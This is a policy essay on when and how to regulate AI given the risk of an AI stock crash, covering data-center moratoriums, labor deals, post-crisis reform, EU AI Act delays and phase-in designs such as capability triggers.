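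The calculation leaves out any harm that AI does while governments wait. Suppose the chance of a crash is 80 percent, so waiting lowers the expected loss from $1 trillion to $900 billion. Suppose also that the rule would remove a 2 percent yearly chance of a disaster costing $3.2 trillion, a tenth of annual US output. Two years without the rule would then add about $128 billion of expected harm, more than the $100 billion that shareholders save. If the yearly chance were 1 percent, the expected harm would be about $64 billion, less than the saving.

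Even this comparison treats a dollar of lost share value as equal to a dollar of damage, which is often wrong. If AI shares fall because a rule makes companies pay for harm they had been causing other people, the shareholders' loss is partly those people's gain. If the shares were overpriced, the rule only makes them fall sooner. But if the rule prevents companies from making useful products, customers lose as well as shareholders, so the fall in share prices understates the harm. A government should therefore ask why a rule would lower share prices before it counts the fall as a cost.

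### Acting during the boom

Senator Bernie Sanders does not think the size of the boom is a reason to delay regulation. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a nationwide moratorium on data centers, to allow time for research and public input, according to WNYC's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*. When a podcast host asked him about a warning that stopping all AI data centers would cause an immediate recession, Sanders replied that the companies should have thought about that before putting so much money into a technology that their own leaders call dangerous. "Reap what you sow," he added, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers*.

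On November 30, the conservative site Townhall covered the reply in *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession* (Bolt, 2026). The headline overstates what Sanders conceded. In the quoted remarks, he agreed that AI significantly affects the economy but did not say his moratorium would cause a recession.

Sanders makes a good point that if companies can escape regulation by becoming too important to the economy, they have a reason to build as fast as possible before anyone stops them. But many of the people a sudden halt would hurt, such as electricians and people saving for retirement, did not decide to build the data centers. Halving AI construction would probably slow the economy without causing a recession by itself, but stopping it all at once would be considerably worse.

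Bernstein and Bloom also want a pause, but they would use it to make a deal. Bernstein was an economic adviser in the Obama administration, and Bloom helped lead its rescue of the car industry. They would have data center companies sign two kinds of binding agreement:

- **Project labor agreements** would set pay and working conditions with unions before construction began. In return, the unions would promise not to strike.
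- **Community benefits agreements** would give residents cheaper electricity and water and pay for local roads, substations and schools. An independent local body would monitor the promises, and companies that broke them would face penalties.

They also want the United States to make more of the equipment itself, though they expect that to take much longer.

Such deals are easiest to make during a boom, when companies are eager to build and can afford concessions. If a data center costs 100 and would be worth 150, the company and its neighbors have a gain of 50 to divide. If a crash cuts the data center's value to 90, nobody will build it and the neighbors get nothing. These deals could also win over construction unions, some of which now oppose moratoriums as a threat to jobs.

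Labor and community agreements don't make AI models safer, so Bernstein and Bloom also want separate safety rules as part of a wider settlement. The demand for American-made equipment could conflict with the rest of the deal, because some transformers already take up to four years to arrive. A pause that lasted until domestic factories caught up would be much longer than most builders could bear.

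### Preparing rules for use after a crash

Congress often passes its largest economic reforms after a crisis, when it has little time to design them. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) proposes that lawmakers start debating reforms now so that they have good ones ready. Besides the limits on circular financing and ownership described earlier, the plan would turn failed companies' data centers into a public cloud, hire laid-off technology workers for government projects, and create a regulator for AI and digital markets.

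The response to the 2008 financial crisis offers some support for this approach. In an interview for *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), Ramzanali noted that Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed a consumer protection agency before the crisis. Congress created one in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Many discussions of larger ideas, such as banking services at post offices, took place about five years after the crisis, when the opportunity had passed. One agency is limited evidence, but an existing proposal has an advantage when legislators are in a hurry.

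A law also has to survive after the crisis ends. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) describes a cycle in which public anger after a crash produces strong laws, and the industry then weakens them once voters lose interest. Coffee traces the pattern to 1720, when Parliament restricted new companies after the South Sea Company's shares collapsed. More recently, the Dodd-Frank Act required regulators to restrict bonuses that encouraged bankers to take dangerous risks. Regulators proposed rules in 2011 and again in 2016 but had adopted none by 2018.

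In 2018 Congress also raised the asset threshold for the strictest bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Ramzanali cites the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank as evidence that Dodd-Frank was inadequate, because the bank was not on the government's list of systemically important institutions. But the bank had about $209 billion of assets, which put it above the original threshold. Its failure is better evidence for Coffee's view that reforms fade than for the view that Congress wrote Dodd-Frank too quickly. Stricter supervision might still not have saved the bank.

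But the American securities laws of the 1930s and the separation of ordinary from investment banking lasted about 50 years with few changes. Coffee thinks voters understood those laws better, partly because the crash of 1929 had more obvious villains. To slow the next rollback, Coffee proposes a permanent watchdog whose members would choose their own successors. It would publicly criticize attempts to weaken the rules and might be able to delay them for up to a year. Congress could still abolish it, so its power would depend mostly on its reputation.

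By contrast, Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that legislators write poor laws in a crisis and that American checks and balances then make those laws hard to repeal. She proposes regular reviews, with laws expiring unless Congress renews them, and more regulatory experiments. Coffee's examples suggest that industry can often get relief without a full repeal. A 2002 law, for example, imposed expensive audits on small companies, and regulators and Congress both cut the requirement back within ten years. An expiry date would also give lobbyists a fixed time to defeat a good law, and they would only have to prevent a vote.

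Preparing for a crash works better for some policies than for others. A plan to reuse abandoned data centers is useful only once some have been abandoned. A ban on circular financing would help more before a crash than after it, when investors would already have lost the money. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer argues that policymakers should prepare now to refuse a rescue. If investors believed policymakers would refuse, that could also discourage risk-taking during the boom. Delaying safety rules until a crash has no benefit, because dangerous models can cause harm whatever happens to share prices.

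### Would a crash help or hurt?

Ramzanali's strategy depends on a crash creating support for reform. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, fears that a crash would instead weaken support for rules against catastrophic risks. In *Bubble Politics*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Leicht points out that advocates of safety rules have built their credibility on predicting rapid progress. If AI shares collapsed, many politicians would conclude that the technology had been overhyped and stop listening to these advocates. But the danger might continue to grow. Leicht expects the leading developers to keep improving their models after a crash, since they have already secured most of the funding for the next few years' computing power.

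Leicht also expects a crash to make populist attacks on AI more attractive. Politicians could then pass harsh rules that do little to reduce the most serious dangers. This seems more likely after the November 2026 elections, in which opposition to data centers won votes from both parties.

Other parts of the argument are less convincing now. In 2025 safety advocates had to persuade politicians that AI would become powerful. By late 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for limits, so a fall in share prices would be a weaker reason to dismiss the danger. But they might stop asking if their companies ran short of money.

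A recession could also weaken support for regulation by making people more worried about jobs. Coffee (2012) notes in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* that even groups that usually represent investors may side with banks against safeguards, because safer banks may lend less, which can cost jobs. Construction unions and local governments might likewise oppose AI rules if nearby data center projects were failing.

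A crash would probably strengthen support for financial reforms and weaken support for limits on training. Voters who had lost money would want restrictions on the deals that lost it, but would have little reason to demand safety tests. The effect on data center rules is harder to predict, because opponents of data centers would be more confident but have fewer new projects to oppose. A serious AI accident would build much more support for safety rules than a crash would, but a government can't responsibly wait for one.

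### A rule can take the blame for a crash

If a government regulates AI shortly before a crash, legislators may repeal the rule even if it did not cause the crash. Suppose AI shares have a 30 percent chance of crashing within two years whatever the government does, and a 50 percent chance that legislators would respond to a crash by repealing a new rule. The rule would then have a 15 percent chance of being repealed over a crash it did not cause.

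President Trump blamed the November 5 fall on the Democrats' victories before the winning candidates had taken office or passed any law. A new federal rule would have been even easier to blame.

Waiting until after the crash would avoid this risk, but the rule would protect nobody in the meantime and might never pass. People can also blame a crash on a lack of rules rather than on the rules themselves, as they did in 2008. Which one they blame may depend mostly on whether the law or the crash came first.

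Legislators could make it harder to blame a rule unfairly for a fall in share prices by having an independent agency publish, before the rule takes effect, an estimate of its cost along with figures on AI companies' debts and share prices. If prices then fell, the agency could check whether companies covered by the rule had lost more than similar companies outside it. If the rule applied only to frontier developers but shares in office landlords and car makers fell just as far, the rule would be an unlikely cause. This evidence would not persuade every critic, but legislators could cite it to defend the rule.

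How easily a rule can be undone also depends on its form. A governor acting alone can withdraw an executive order, including the one behind New York's data center pause. Repealing a federal law takes both houses of Congress and usually the president, although Coffee's examples show that regulators can weaken a law in less visible ways.

### Ways to soften the shock

Governments can also regulate now but spread out the effects. China's overnight ban on for-profit tutoring gave companies no time to change their business. Several designs would give AI companies more warning, though each has a drawback.

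| Design | Who benefits most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Start date announced in advance | workers and lenders, who have time to adjust | share prices fall at once anyway, and opponents have longer to fight the rule |
| Duties phased in over time | companies and regulators that are still learning | harm can continue until the later duties begin |
| Exemption for projects under way | lenders to half-built data centers | companies may rush to start building |
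| Capability trigger | companies whose models never become dangerous | regulators may not notice that a model has reached the trigger |

Announcing a rule in advance does little to protect shareholders. Suppose a rule will take 10 percent of the earlier example company's annual cash flow. If the rule starts immediately, the company loses 10 percent of its value. If investors learn today that it will start in three years, the company still loses about 9 percent today, because most of its value comes from later profits. The main benefit of advance notice is that builders can finish projects and lenders can make smaller loans. The delay also puts the rule at risk, because a crash could come before it starts. If the chance of a crash is 20 percent each year, the chance of one within three years is 49 percent.

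American states have already delayed and phased in AI laws. The Illinois and New York laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, but Illinois does not require independent audits until 2028, which gives auditors time to develop methods and hire staff. Neither law is strict enough to have caused much of a shock even without the delay. The same approach would matter more for a strict rule, such as one requiring outside tests before release.

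The EU has shown that an announced date can change at the last minute. The AI Act became law in August 2024. Its duties for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose workers, were due to begin on August 2, 2026, and its duties for high-risk AI built into other products were due a year later. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, which are delays of 16 months and one year. The change became law on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

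Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU waited so that companies would first have the technical standards and official guidelines meant to show them how to comply. This supports Thierer's broader worry that governments regulate before they know how. It also complicates Coffee's view that European rules are better protected from retreat, since the EU postponed these rules before they began to apply. But the same law also banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, and the EU could begin fining providers of general-purpose models in August, as planned.

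Last-minute changes also lead companies to take the next deadline less seriously. Those that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that ignored the deadline saved some. A government could avoid this by setting a date only after the standards exist, or by linking the date to them from the start. For example, the duties could begin 12 months after a public body publishes the standards, with a final deadline so that nobody can delay them forever.

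Exempting projects under way can also set off a rush to build. In the earlier example, the threat of restrictions made it worth waiting a year before building a data center. If the government promises to exempt any center that has already broken ground, building immediately yields a profit of 50 whatever the legislature decides, so the company and its rivals start to build. A government that wants to protect existing lenders without causing a rush can exempt only projects that had permits and financing before it announced the rule.

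With capability triggers, governments don't have to choose a date. A law could require stricter testing or a pause once a model can, for example, carry out a major cyberattack without help. If progress stalled, the rule would never apply, so investors would have less to fear from passing it early. If progress continued, the strictest duties would take effect once models became dangerous. But someone has to measure the ability reliably, and a developer might avoid running the test or train a model to stop just short of the threshold. A trigger based on computing power is easier to check but less closely related to danger, because engineers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same computing power.

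Gan compares rules for pacing AI development. If a government fixes how much computing power developers devote to safety, companies and their investors can predict the delays, but the remaining danger depends on how well the research goes. If it caps the danger instead, the public gets a firmer limit on risk, but companies can't know how long they will have to wait. A legislature could limit both kinds of uncertainty by passing a cap with a maximum delay, but it would have to decide in advance what happens if the research isn't finished by then.
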